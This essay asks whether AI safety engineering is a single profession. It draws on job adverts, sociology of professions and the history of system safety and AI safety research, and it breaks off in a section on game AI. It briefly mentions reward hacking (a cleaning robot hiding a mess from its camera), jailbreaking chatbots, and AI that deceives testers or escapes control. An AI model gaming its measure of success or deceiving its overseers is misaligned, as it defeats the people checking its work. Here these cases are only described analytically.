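# Is AI safety engineering one profession or several?

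## What is an AI safety engineer, and what would make the job a profession?

An AI safety engineer works to keep systems that contain artificial intelligence from causing harm. The work varies by employer. People with this title, or one close to it, write software that catches abusive messages on chat services, test whether the models behind chatbots could help with a cyber-attack, work out how a driverless car might misread a road, and assemble the evidence a certifier requires before a robot works next to people. Some of them trained in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data. Others trained in the safety of machinery, vehicles or industrial plants and began working on AI when those products started to include it. Whether they all belong to one profession affects how they should train, who is fit to judge their work and whether a government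 could sensibly license them.

### What employers ask for

OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* is a job advertisement from a frontier laboratory, a company whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable of their time. The engineer builds and maintains anti-abuse and content moderation systems, works with researchers to measure how well the models' behaviour matches human values, and resolves live incidents. OpenAI wants someone who has run software services at a fast-growing company and can fix them quickly when they break. Past work on fraud or abuse helps, but OpenAI will accept an eagerness to work on present-day safety problems instead.

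Roblox, a platform where users build games and play each other's, has a similar but more senior post. Its *Principal Machine Learning Engineer, Content Safety* will set the company's technical strategy for automated moderation over three to five years. The systems have to catch material that breaks the rules before it reaches the platform's more than 100 million daily users. Roblox expects the engineer to build datasets where none exist and to spend 30 to 40 per cent of their time on ordinary backend and integration code.

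The work is quite different at a vehicle maker. Woven by Toyota's *ML/AI Safety Engineer* concerns software for driver assistance and automated driving. The engineer writes requirements for the model, its training data and the surrounding design, based on the ways a machine-learning component could endanger people. Each requirement and the test that checks it must link to each other, so that an auditor can trace the chain in either direction. Candidates must know ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in car electronics. They must also have practical experience with ISO 21448, on systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation on the road, and ISO 8800, on AI in road vehicles.

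*Senior System Engineer* (2026), a listing on an investor's job board, describes a role at Rhoda AI, which builds humanoid robots. The engineer leads sessions to identify hazards using STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), in which analysts go through the commands a controller can issue and ask when each would be unsafe. The engineer also has to check that retraining the robot's AI model has not undone previously safe behaviour, and to compile the evidence for formal certification.

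Saphira AI, a small firm that sells software to the safety and compliance teams of hardware companies, does not mention AI in the job title. Its *Senior Industrial Functional Safety Engineer* will guide customers through risk assessment and certification of robots and industrial machines. Experience with cars alone is not enough, so this employer does not treat even two branches of conventional safety engineering as fully interchangeable.

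| Employer | Experience | Degree | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (AI safety post) | Running production software; no number of years | None named | None named |
| Roblox | 8+ years of large-scale machine learning | None named | None named |
| Woven by Toyota | 5+ years in safety-critical automotive work or production development, 2+ in AI safety | Bachelor's or master's | Nice to have |
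| Rhoda AI | Designing AI-based safety systems for complex machines; STPA | Bachelor's | Preferred |
| Saphira AI | 5+ years in functional safety or safety consulting | None named | Expected, from a TÜV (a German inspection body) or similar |

The jobs differ in the kind of experience they require. Seniority does not explain the differences, since Roblox asks for more years than Woven by Toyota does. OpenAI hires for both kinds of job. Its *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* will analyse how robots could hurt people, write the argument that they are safe and prepare for certification. Experience of standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, is preferred. Hardly any of this overlaps with the company's moderation post, so an excellent candidate for one could have no chance at the other.

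Some employers want both backgrounds. Arm, which designs computer chips, wants its *Senior Principal Architect AI Safety* (2026) to have ten years in semiconductors or embedded systems, knowledge of AI software, and experience of the vehicle and industrial standards. Rhoda AI likewise wants people who can run a structured safety analysis and who know enough machine learning to understand how a learned model fails when conditions drift away from its training data.

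Job titles are an unreliable guide to who does AI safety engineering. People who follow hiring at the laboratories claim that "AI safety engineer" is falling out of use there, and that most of the work now appears under names such as evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm), preparedness and misuse prevention. *Join our team*, the job openings page of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits this claim. It lists several hundred titles, but "AI Safety" appears only once, in a fellowship programme. Eighteen titles contain the word "Safeguards", three belong to a Frontier Red Team and two to Alignment Science.

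Some jobs with other titles involve nearly the same work. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* monitors models and prevents misuse, which is close to what OpenAI advertises as AI safety. Anthropic describes the work of a research engineer in Alignment Science as experimental research on AI safety. Other titles cover work that has little in common with either. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* forecasts how advanced models could assist attackers or escape human control. Despite its title, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is a job for a web developer with at least five years' experience, who will build internal tools for labelling data and reviewing cases where the models failed. It does not require direct experience of AI.

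One list from one date cannot show that the title is disappearing, and it still seems to be in use outside the largest laboratories. Arm and Rhoda AI both advertised "AI Safety" posts in the summer of 2026. A third-party job board listed a *Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment* post at the chatbot company Character.AI, which asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. AI governance work also appears under other titles. Woven by Toyota's *Functional Safety Engineer II* role includes helping with guidelines for governing AI systems, but a search for "AI safety" in job titles would miss it.

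### The basic vocabulary

Several terms in these advertisements have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. An icy front step is a hazard even on a day when nobody slips. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so the same ice poses a greater risk on a step that an elderly neighbour climbs every morning than on one behind a locked shed. A handrail lowers the risk without removing the hazard, because the step is still icy.

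Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. An example is the switch that cuts a microwave oven's power when the door opens. The oven's metal casing also protects the cook, but it is not part of functional safety because it performs no action.

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough. For example, many countries require regular roadworthiness tests for cars. A mechanic measures the brakes and records the result, so that nobody has to take the owner's word that they are fine.

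A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, a parent might argue that their daughter can safely walk to school alone, by a particular route and in daylight, because she has only one road to cross, a warden stands at the crossing, and she has done it properly ten times with an adult watching. The argument would no longer be valid if the family moved house, which is why the definition includes the stated use and environment.

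Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a cover letter is any good wants a frank answer, but if training rewarded replies that people liked, the model may praise the letter even if it is bad. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, much as a parent might give a toddler an empty medicine bottle to see whether the childproof cap holds. Such a test shows what the child or the model is able to do, while alignment concerns what the model is inclined to do.

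The terms "hazard", "functional safety" and "safety case" come from the engineering of machines and plants, while "alignment" and "capability evaluation" come from AI research. Woven by Toyota, Rhoda AI and Saphira AI write about hazards in their advertisements, but the word does not appear in Roblox's advertisement or OpenAI's moderation post. This difference in vocabulary need not mean that the groups face different problems. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, and a model that flatters a user about a dangerous plan is in such a state. It is harder to say whether the methods engineers developed for finding hazards in machines would find this one.

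### What separates a profession from a job

Sociologists have long argued about what makes an occupation a profession, partly because people in so many occupations want the title. In "The Professionalization of Everyone?" (1964), the American sociologist Harold Wilensky compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time. They set up training schools, which eventually become part of universities, and then form an association. The association campaigns for legal protection of the work, and a formal code of ethics tends to come last.

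Wilensky argued that most occupations would never gain the authority of medicine or law. To do so, an occupation must find a technical basis for its work, claim the work as its own, tie both to standards of training, and persuade the public that its members deserve trust. He saw two main obstacles. The first is knowledge that is either so vague that anybody can claim to have it or so narrow that an employer can teach it as a routine. AI safety could fail in either way, since "think about what might go wrong" is too vague to found a profession on and skill with one company's moderation software is too narrow. The second obstacle is employment in large organisations, where duty to the public competes with the employer's wishes. This could affect AI safety too, since all the posts above are salaried.

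The American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions have to be studied through the work they do and their rivals for it. He thought that the attention to schools, associations and codes missed this main point. He described a profession as an exclusive occupational group whose members apply fairly abstract knowledge to particular cases. He called its hold on a kind of work its jurisdiction, which it can claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. The work a profession controls in practice can differ from what it controls in law, because people who work side by side often do each other's tasks regardless of the law.

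One of Abbott's cases is the treatment of personal troubles in the United States. In the nineteenth century people took such troubles mostly to the clergy. Neurologists then claimed part of the field by describing the troubles as disorders of the nerves, and psychiatrists took it over with a different theory. The distress was there throughout, but a different group's description of it came to prevail. Abstract knowledge matters so much in Abbott's theory because a group with general principles can redescribe a new problem as one of its own.

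The same kind of contest could easily arise in AI. Suppose a humanoid robot lets go of a box above someone's foot. A safety engineer may see an unsafe command that the design should have blocked. A machine-learning researcher may see a model that generalised badly to an unfamiliar situation, and a security specialist would want to know whether someone had tampered with the input. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair, paid for by a different department.

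### Four tests

Wilensky and Abbott disagree about what drives professionalization, but together their accounts give four tests of whether an occupation is a profession, and most occupations meet each test to a degree.

Wilensky and Abbott both treat shared abstract knowledge as part of a profession. For Wilensky it is the technical basis of the work, and for Abbott it is the means by which a profession claims new problems. Members of a profession should have learned principles that apply across their cases. If AI safety engineering is one profession, an engineer from a car company should be able to use those principles to understand a chatbot's failure. The knowledge also has to be in some way specific to the occupation. Many AI safety jobs involve Python and statistics, but these are just as common among people who design advertising systems.

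People can know the same things and still disagree about what good work is, so shared standards for judging work need a separate test. Wilensky observed that professionals expect to answer to their colleagues for the quality of their work, since a client often cannot judge it. A vehicle safety assessor and an evaluator of frontier models could review each other's files to see whether they agree about which work was competent. Rhoda AI's engineer prepares evidence for an outside assessor, while Roblox wants systems that catch harmful content proactively at very large scale and is more likely to judge success by rates and trends on a live service.

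Control of entry means that someone besides the individual employer decides who may do the work. Wilensky's training standards and legal protection both lead to this. The advertisements show little of it so far. OpenAI asks for no prior experience in safety or alignment for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* post, while for another post, in safety oversight, it looks for four or more years in AI safety and a doctorate or other degree in a relevant field. OpenAI set both standards itself and could change either at any time. Saphira AI's preference for a certificate from an outside body is closer to control of entry, but an employer's preference is much weaker than a legal requirement.

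Abbott's central concern is recognised jurisdiction. Other people have to accept some task as belonging to this occupation, such as signing the statement that a system is safe to release. The variety of job titles is weak evidence against such a jurisdiction. If "Safeguards" and "AI Safety" engineers do the same work, the label doesn't identify a distinct kind of work, but surgeons and psychiatrists also have different titles, and both are doctors.

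An occupation can meet one of these tests without meeting another. Most American states license barbers, which is the strictest form of control over entry, but few sociologists would say that barbering requires as much abstract knowledge as medicine. Practitioners may also share a deep body of theory in a field that anyone is free to enter.

### Three possible answers

The strongest answer is that AI safety engineering is one profession, or is well on the way to becoming one. If so, engineers would be able to move between cars, chatbots and industrial plants with modest retraining, because the same principles would apply to each product. They would accept each other's judgments about whether work was sound, and outsiders would turn to them as a single group. A common textbook or association would be some evidence for this, but anyone can found an association, so careers that cross between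 settings would be better evidence.

Another answer is a shared core with specialisms, as in medicine. A psychiatrist cannot do a surgeon's job, but both studied anatomy and physiology, learned to take a history and reach a diagnosis, and needed a licence before they specialised. For AI safety, the evidence would be a body of methods that engineers in every setting need and use, along with substantial knowledge specific to each setting. The main difficulty is deciding how substantial the core must be. All careful engineers identify dangers early and keep good records, so a core made only of those practices would not distinguish AI safety engineers from other engineers. The answer becomes convincing if a specific technique, such as a hazard analysis or a safety case, is useful in several settings and practitioners in each can tell a good one from a bad one.

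These may also be unrelated occupations that share a name. In American English, "engineer" covers both the person who designs a railway bridge and the person who drives the train across it. Evidence for this answer would be methods that stop working outside the setting they came from, employers who give no credit for experience elsewhere, and groups that neither read nor review each other's work. Hospitals employ both surgeons and accountants, so a company employing both a moderation engineer and a robot safety engineer is only weak evidence that the two share a profession.

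## How did separate groups come to share the name, and how closely are they connected now?

The phrase "AI safety engineering" came into use around 2011. Safety engineering was already about fifty years old, and its practitioners had worried about software since at least the 1980s. The researchers who took up the new phrase came mostly from computer science and philosophy, and many were concerned about machines that nobody had built yet. The two groups had different founders and went to different conferences.

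### From missiles to a general standard

System safety, the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, took shape in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and early 1960s. Until then, aircraft makers had learned about safety largely by investigating crashes and correcting the design. This worked poorly for liquid-fuelled missiles, which could destroy their silos the first time something went wrong, as several Atlas missiles did. The causes often lay in how equipment, crews and procedures worked together, which no single contractor was required to examine.

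The US Air Force began requiring contractors to search for hazards during design, and in 1962 it issued a system safety specification for ballistic missiles. In 1969 the Department of Defense extended the approach to military systems generally with its standard MIL-STD-882. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after a launch pad fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967.

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the same period to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an event that must not happen, such as an unintended launch, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching failures whose frequency someone can estimate. Suppose an unintended launch would require two switches to fail, and each fails once in a thousand trials. If the failures are independent,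 the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if a power surge can trip both switches at once, the true risk may be far higher, and much of the analyst's skill lies in finding such shared causes.

Software did not fit this arithmetic, because a program does not wear out. A program with a mistake in it will go wrong whenever the same conditions recur, and so will a backup computer running the same program. Nancy Leveson, an American computer scientist, set out the problem in "Software Safety: Why, What, and How" (1986). A program can hurt people only through whatever it controls, so she wanted engineers to analyse the program and the machine together.

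The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, became the standard example. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and some of them died. Leveson and Clark Turner later reconstructed the accidents. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from the older machines. Without the interlocks, coding errors that had been harmless in those machines could kill patients. By the end of the decade, Canadian regulators were also struggling to decide whether to trust the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear plant.

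People with these concerns have been able to meet since 1979 at SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, which was held for the 45th time in September 2026.

The International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, in 1998. Engineers who follow it identify each safety function, an action that keeps a system safe, such as closing a valve. They then rate how reliably each function must work on a scale of four safety integrity levels, and use stricter development methods at the higher levels. Committees later adapted the standard for particular industries, including cars, whose version is ISO 26262.

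A table of software techniques in IEC 61508 also gives early guidance on AI, marking its use to correct faults as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level except the lowest. Engineers who trained on the standard therefore first encountered AI as something to keep out of safety functions.

### A new science of safety engineering

The other line began with the fear that machines far more intelligent than people might end humanity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about this danger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought the language of engineering to the discussion in a 2011 conference paper, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach".

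Yampolskiy thought researchers were wrong to try to build machines that make ethical decisions. He called for a new science of safety engineering for intelligent agents, and challenged his colleagues to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. He and Joshua Fox developed the idea further in "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" (2013). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of what people can do.

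Yampolskiy called for a new science even though the American military had had a standard for safety engineering since 1969. One reason for a new science is that a fault tree describes a fixed design, so it would be out of date as soon as the machine redesigned itself. Yampolskiy also asked for mathematical proof of safety, which was unusual in the older discipline. Safety engineers do use proof for parts of a program. For a whole system, such as a chemical plant, they normally argue that the remaining risk is low enough, and most would be suspicious of a claim to have proved it safe.

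"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, brought the subject closer to everyday machine learning. Their main example is a cleaning robot, which illustrates five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess so that its camera no longer sees one, and scores this as a clean floor.
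- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to check every action, so it must learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

An engineer from the missile programmes would probably blame the broken vase on a missing requirement, since nobody had told the robot to leave the furniture intact. The two groups differ more in their usual remedies than in the problems they face. Amodei and his colleagues looked mainly at how the robot learns, and considered penalising it for disturbing its surroundings. A safety engineer would be at least as likely to limit the arm's speed or keep the robot out of the room with the vase.

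Companies and public bodies soon backed this second line of work. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart within its national standards agency. Both have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The institutes' names, like job titles at the laboratories, have been unstable. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the British body is now the AI Security Institute.

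### Attempts to join the two lines

In 2018 the organisers of a new workshop at SafeComp put Yampolskiy's phrase in its title. The call for papers, WAISE's *First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, covers all five problems from Amodei and his colleagues, along with safety standards and certification. The steering committee included Yampolskiy; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on aligning AI with human preferences; and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on the safety of driverless cars. The committee therefore included members of both groups from the start.

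SafeComp scheduled the workshop's ninth edition for September 2026. The papers come more from one side than the committee did. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (Törngren, Gallina and colleagues) includes nine papers from WAISE. Their topics include robots that work beside people, unsafe interactions between vehicle functions, and missing data in a system that predicts complications of diabetes. Judging by the titles, only one of the nine is about a problem that a chatbot company's safety staff would consider part of their job. It concerns jailbreaking, the practice of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

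Safety engineers at these meetings have also begun to treat language models as tools. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* for 2024 invited papers on using them to engineer safety-critical systems, and one of the nine papers from 2025 is about drawing up fault trees with generative AI. Others study the models as possible parts of a product. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* for 2026 includes a paper by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues on the functional safety of language models in cars. This interest in the frontier laboratories' products is a weaker connection than working with the people who develop them.

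Another workshop series, SafeAI, approached the same gap from the AI side. It began in January 2019 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large general meeting for AI researchers. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one of the organisers. The first workshop included 22 papers (CSER, *SafeAI Workshop*, 2019). Its programme began with an invited talk on why an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, a single numerical scale on which it ranks every outcome, followed by a session on planning for autonomous systems (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, 2019).

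SafeAI and WAISE describe their aims in almost identical words because Huáscar Espinoza, then at the French research institute CEA LIST, helped to organise both.

Several people took part in more than one of these workshops. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped organise SafeAI-2023 (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*). Both also helped organise a sister workshop in South Korea the next year, as did Espinoza (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*). Russell, who was on the first WAISE committee, co-wrote a paper on learning rewards from several teachers for SafeAI 2023 (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Proceedings of the Workshop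 on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)*).

The 2024 report also lists about forty reviewers, including people from Audi, BMW, Renault, Thales, NASA and Britain's defence laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The list doesn't show who attended, and researchers at those AI laboratories have plenty of other places to publish. Still, the workshop was meant to join AI safety to safety engineering, and its reviewers came mainly from universities, public research institutes and conventional industry. One keynote speaker described how to certify machine learning for aircraft. The workshop was also small. The committee received eleven submissions and accepted eight.

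The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell helped found, was a more ambitious attempt to bring people together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It aimed to unite researchers on advanced AI with researchers on the present social effects of AI, but functional safety engineers have no obvious place in either group. Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI for bringing safety and ethics together but point out that its call for papers still puts them in separate tracks.

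The University of York has tried to train people who can work in both groups. York was a centre of safety engineering long before the current interest in AI. Its doctoral centre for safe AI, which took its first students in 2024, draws on law and philosophy as well as computer science. Workshops bring together people who have already finished their training, whereas doctoral students can learn hazard analysis and machine learning before they join either group. It will be worth watching whether York's graduates move between carmakers and frontier laboratories.

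### How large is the gap?

Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They use "AI ethics" to mean research on topics such as discrimination, transparency and accountability in systems already in use. They collected 102,329 papers that appeared between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

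Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its keywords, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety. Only 9.5 per cent of papers contained both kinds of keyword. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same camp, a tendency network researchers call homophily.

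Some of the separation comes from labelling authors by their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels tend to match. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written with someone with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Any link between the two groups must therefore involve an author whose work includes both. Such authors make up 51 per cent of the network, which suggests a less divided field than the 83.1 per cent figure does. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or redrawn the links at random, but neither comparison removes this effect.

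The same study also found that the connections between safety and ethics depend on few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between someone in safety and someone in ethics, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific professors, and only a small part of the dependence here is specific to safety and ethics. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent.

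A more informative measure is the share of safety–ethics pairs linked by five or fewer steps from co-author to co-author. That share was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The gap seems to be real, but smaller than the headline number suggests.

This is only indirect evidence about functional safety, because the twelve conferences do not include SafeComp or any other functional safety venue. An engineer who writes safety arguments for industrial robots would be missing from the network unless she also published on machine learning. The result shows that people can attend the same conferences, study the same models and still work mostly apart. Functional safety engineers might be even more separate, since they have their own conferences and often different employers, but Roytburg and Miller did not measure this.

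Researchers could directly test how closely the groups are connected by counting how often SafeComp papers and alignment papers cite each other, or by following a large number of engineers as they change jobs. Individual careers show that people can move between the groups, but not how common this is. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, assessed safety-critical systems, including some for nuclear plants, before she worked at OpenAI, where she co-wrote a hazard analysis framework for language models that generate code.

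### Should an aim or a method define the field?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should be defined by its purpose, so that research belongs to it if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased facial recognition then counts just as much as work on a superintelligence that escapes control. They defend this definition against two narrower ones, one that restricts AI safety mainly to future catastrophes and another that makes it a branch of safety engineering.

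Their case against the engineering definition starts with a dilemma about what "safety engineering" means. If it means any effort to prevent harm, the definition is no different from their own. To differ, it must refer to methods that are distinctive of safety engineering, and research would then belong to AI safety to the extent that it uses those methods. They accept that much technical work would pass this test. For instance, checking how a model handles unfamiliar inputs resembles reliability engineering, and studying badly specified rewards can be a form of hazard identification.

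Defining AI safety by its engineering methods would exclude other research. Bostrom and others have argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, which is a philosophical claim that no engineering method produced. The definition would also exclude proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that a definition that excludes such central topics picks out the wrong field. They also expect it to do damage, because funders would neglect the excluded work and governments would not consult the people who do it. A company could then boast of its commitment to safety while ignoring any research that did not look like engineering.

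Their picture of safety engineering is perhaps too narrow. They describe it as dealing with engineered systems in their social setting, and system safety arose partly because crews and procedures had contributed to the missile accidents. Licensing would also be familiar to anyone who has worked in a nuclear plant. They maintain that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. This is plausible for a system that deceives its testers, but less so for a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers left something out of the specification. The argument about acquiring resources is still hard to fit into any engineering method, so a weaker version of their objection holds.

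Their practical argument also has a problem. They imagine a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than one that first excludes some projects. It probably would if it could make the ranking, but real funders have to choose between, say, a test for deceptive behaviour and a study of biased lending with little idea of how much harm either will prevent. These funders rely on experts, who use the methods of their own fields to tell good work from bad, and a shared aim does not provide those methods.

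### Is it the old discipline in a new field?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, come closer to saying that the two lines are one. They regard AI safety research as a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they want a field open to people who do not share the concern about human extinction, but they differ in looking to traditional safety engineering for its foundations.

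Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from eleven influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that cause a model to make errors. Theoretical work on superintelligence made up a small part of the papers.

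Much AI safety research resembles work in older fields. Making a classifier work on imperfect data resembles reliability engineering. Keeping a learning agent within set limits has a parallel in control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. Training agents in simulation before using them in the real world is like training pilots in a flight simulator.

These are similarities of subject, which can arise without any contact between the groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not examine whether the AI papers cite safety engineers or use their techniques. Their selection also makes such contact hard to find, because they left out papers whose contribution was specific to a narrow application. They could easily have excluded a detailed hazard analysis for one kind of braking system, which is just the sort of paper a safety engineer would write. Their search word "robust" also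 brings in statistical work on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as continuing the tradition of aviation safety.

Despite the parallels, the groups also judge success differently. A machine-learning researcher might publish a method that raises a classifier's accuracy on distorted images from 90 to 95 per cent. An engineer who has to keep a press from closing on somebody's hand would want to know whether the remaining errors are random or all occur when the operator wears dark gloves, and what else will stop the press when the classifier is wrong. Both care about reliability, but they would need some preparation before they could referee each other's results.

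### Does a common aim make a common profession?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini aim to define a field of research, and they accept that the same work can belong to several disciplines. Members of a profession, unlike those of a field, need to be able to judge one another's work. Driving examiners, paramedics and the engineers who design crash barriers all work to reduce road deaths, but they belong to different professions. They know different things, and a paramedic's approval of a crash barrier would be worth very little. If AI safety includes everyone who tries to reduce harm from AI, it includes philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. The wider the field becomes, the less likely it is that all its members could judge one another's work.

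The engineering definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject is more useful for this purpose because it picks people out by a distinctive set of methods, which is close to the shared abstract knowledge that both Wilensky and Abbott expected of a profession. One can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of the research field and still hold that AI safety *engineering*, as an occupation within it, requires hazard analysis. That requirement may not describe the people who now have the title, since OpenAI does not mention hazard analysis in its advertisement for a moderation engineer.

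If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are right about continuity, the case for one profession is stronger, because carmakers' engineers and alignment researchers would have inherited some of the same principles. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have shown that the two groups work on comparable problems, but they would also need to show that someone trained in one tradition can use that training in the other. One place to look for evidence is safety cases for frontier models, which borrow a form of argument from safety engineering.

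Groups with separate origins can become one profession or remain several. For centuries in Britain, physicians studied at universities, while surgeons learned a craft and belonged to the same company as the barbers. They remained separate occupations even though both wanted their patients to recover. The Medical Act of 1858 put them on a single register, and from 1886 new doctors had to qualify in medicine, surgery and midwifery. Common training and examinations, backed by law, made them one profession. By comparison, safety engineers and AI safety researchers so far share only a few joint workshops and a doctoral centre in York.

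## What does safety mean for AI in a video game?

Most AI in video games controls characters, and a character that misbehaves usually spoils the game without hurting anyone. Players can still come to harm, mainly from other players in chat and, more recently, from characters with AI-generated dialogue. Researchers outside the games industry have also used games to study how AI systems misbehave, but that work has little to do with protecting players.

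### How a guard decides what to do

In the games industry, "game AI" means the software behind characters that no player controls. Much of it involves no machine learning. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) describe the usual methods in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on their work at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

A finite-state machine gives a character a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A guard's states might be patrolling, investigating a noise and chasing an intruder. Three states allow up to six transitions (3 × 2), but ten allow up to ninety (10 × 9), which is one reason large state machines are hard to maintain.

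A behaviour tree puts the same decisions in order of priority:

1. **Chase:** if the player is in sight, run over and make an arrest.
2. **Investigate:** if there has been a noise, walk to where it came from and look around.
3. **Patrol:** walk the usual route.

The game runs through this tree from the top, often many times a second. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) explains that each step returns success, failure or "running", which means it has not finished. If a branch fails, the game tries the next one down. When the guard sees and hears nothing, Chase and Investigate both fail, so the guard patrols. When the player knocks over a bottle, Investigate stops failing and the guard walks towards the sound. If the player then steps into view, Chase takes over on the next pass because it is higher in the list, so nobody has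 to write a separate rule for switching from investigating to chasing.

Suppose a crate blocks the way to the bottle, but the game's navigation map shows clear floor. The walking step keeps returning "running" instead of succeeding or failing, so the guard walks against the crate indefinitely. A programmer could add a time limit, so that after ten seconds the step fails, the game deletes its record of the noise, and the guard returns to his route.

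A planner starts from a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and effects. If a guard's goal is to arrest an intruder behind a locked door, and the key is in the guardroom, the planner works backwards from the arrest and has the guard fetch the key, unlock the door and arrest the intruder. The designers don't have to foresee that sequence, but the search can become very slow as the number of actions grows.

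### Stuck guards and unbeatable goalkeepers

The guard's pushing against the crate is a quality defect. It may annoy the player, but it is not a hazard. The same program could be hazardous in a robot. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) recount in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* that behaviour trees began in computer games and were later adopted by roboticists. A warehouse robot that keeps pushing against an obstacle could crush someone's foot.

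An unfair opponent is also a quality defect. Sestini and colleagues worked on the goalkeeper in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25, whose state machine made him switch abruptly between kinds of movement. They replaced the part that positions him with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The new goalkeeper saved 10 per cent more shots, but their main aim was to make him move like a person. They point out that a superhuman opponent can frustrate players, and that it is easier to train an opponent to win than to play believably. A designer might reasonably make a goalkeeper worse on purpose, but would have little reason to do the same to a safety device such as a smoke alarm.

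Studios have traditionally found such defects by having people play the game. Testing small pieces of code automatically is often difficult, according to *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), because a game's state changes constantly and is hard to capture in a program. Several studios are now trying to automate the playing.

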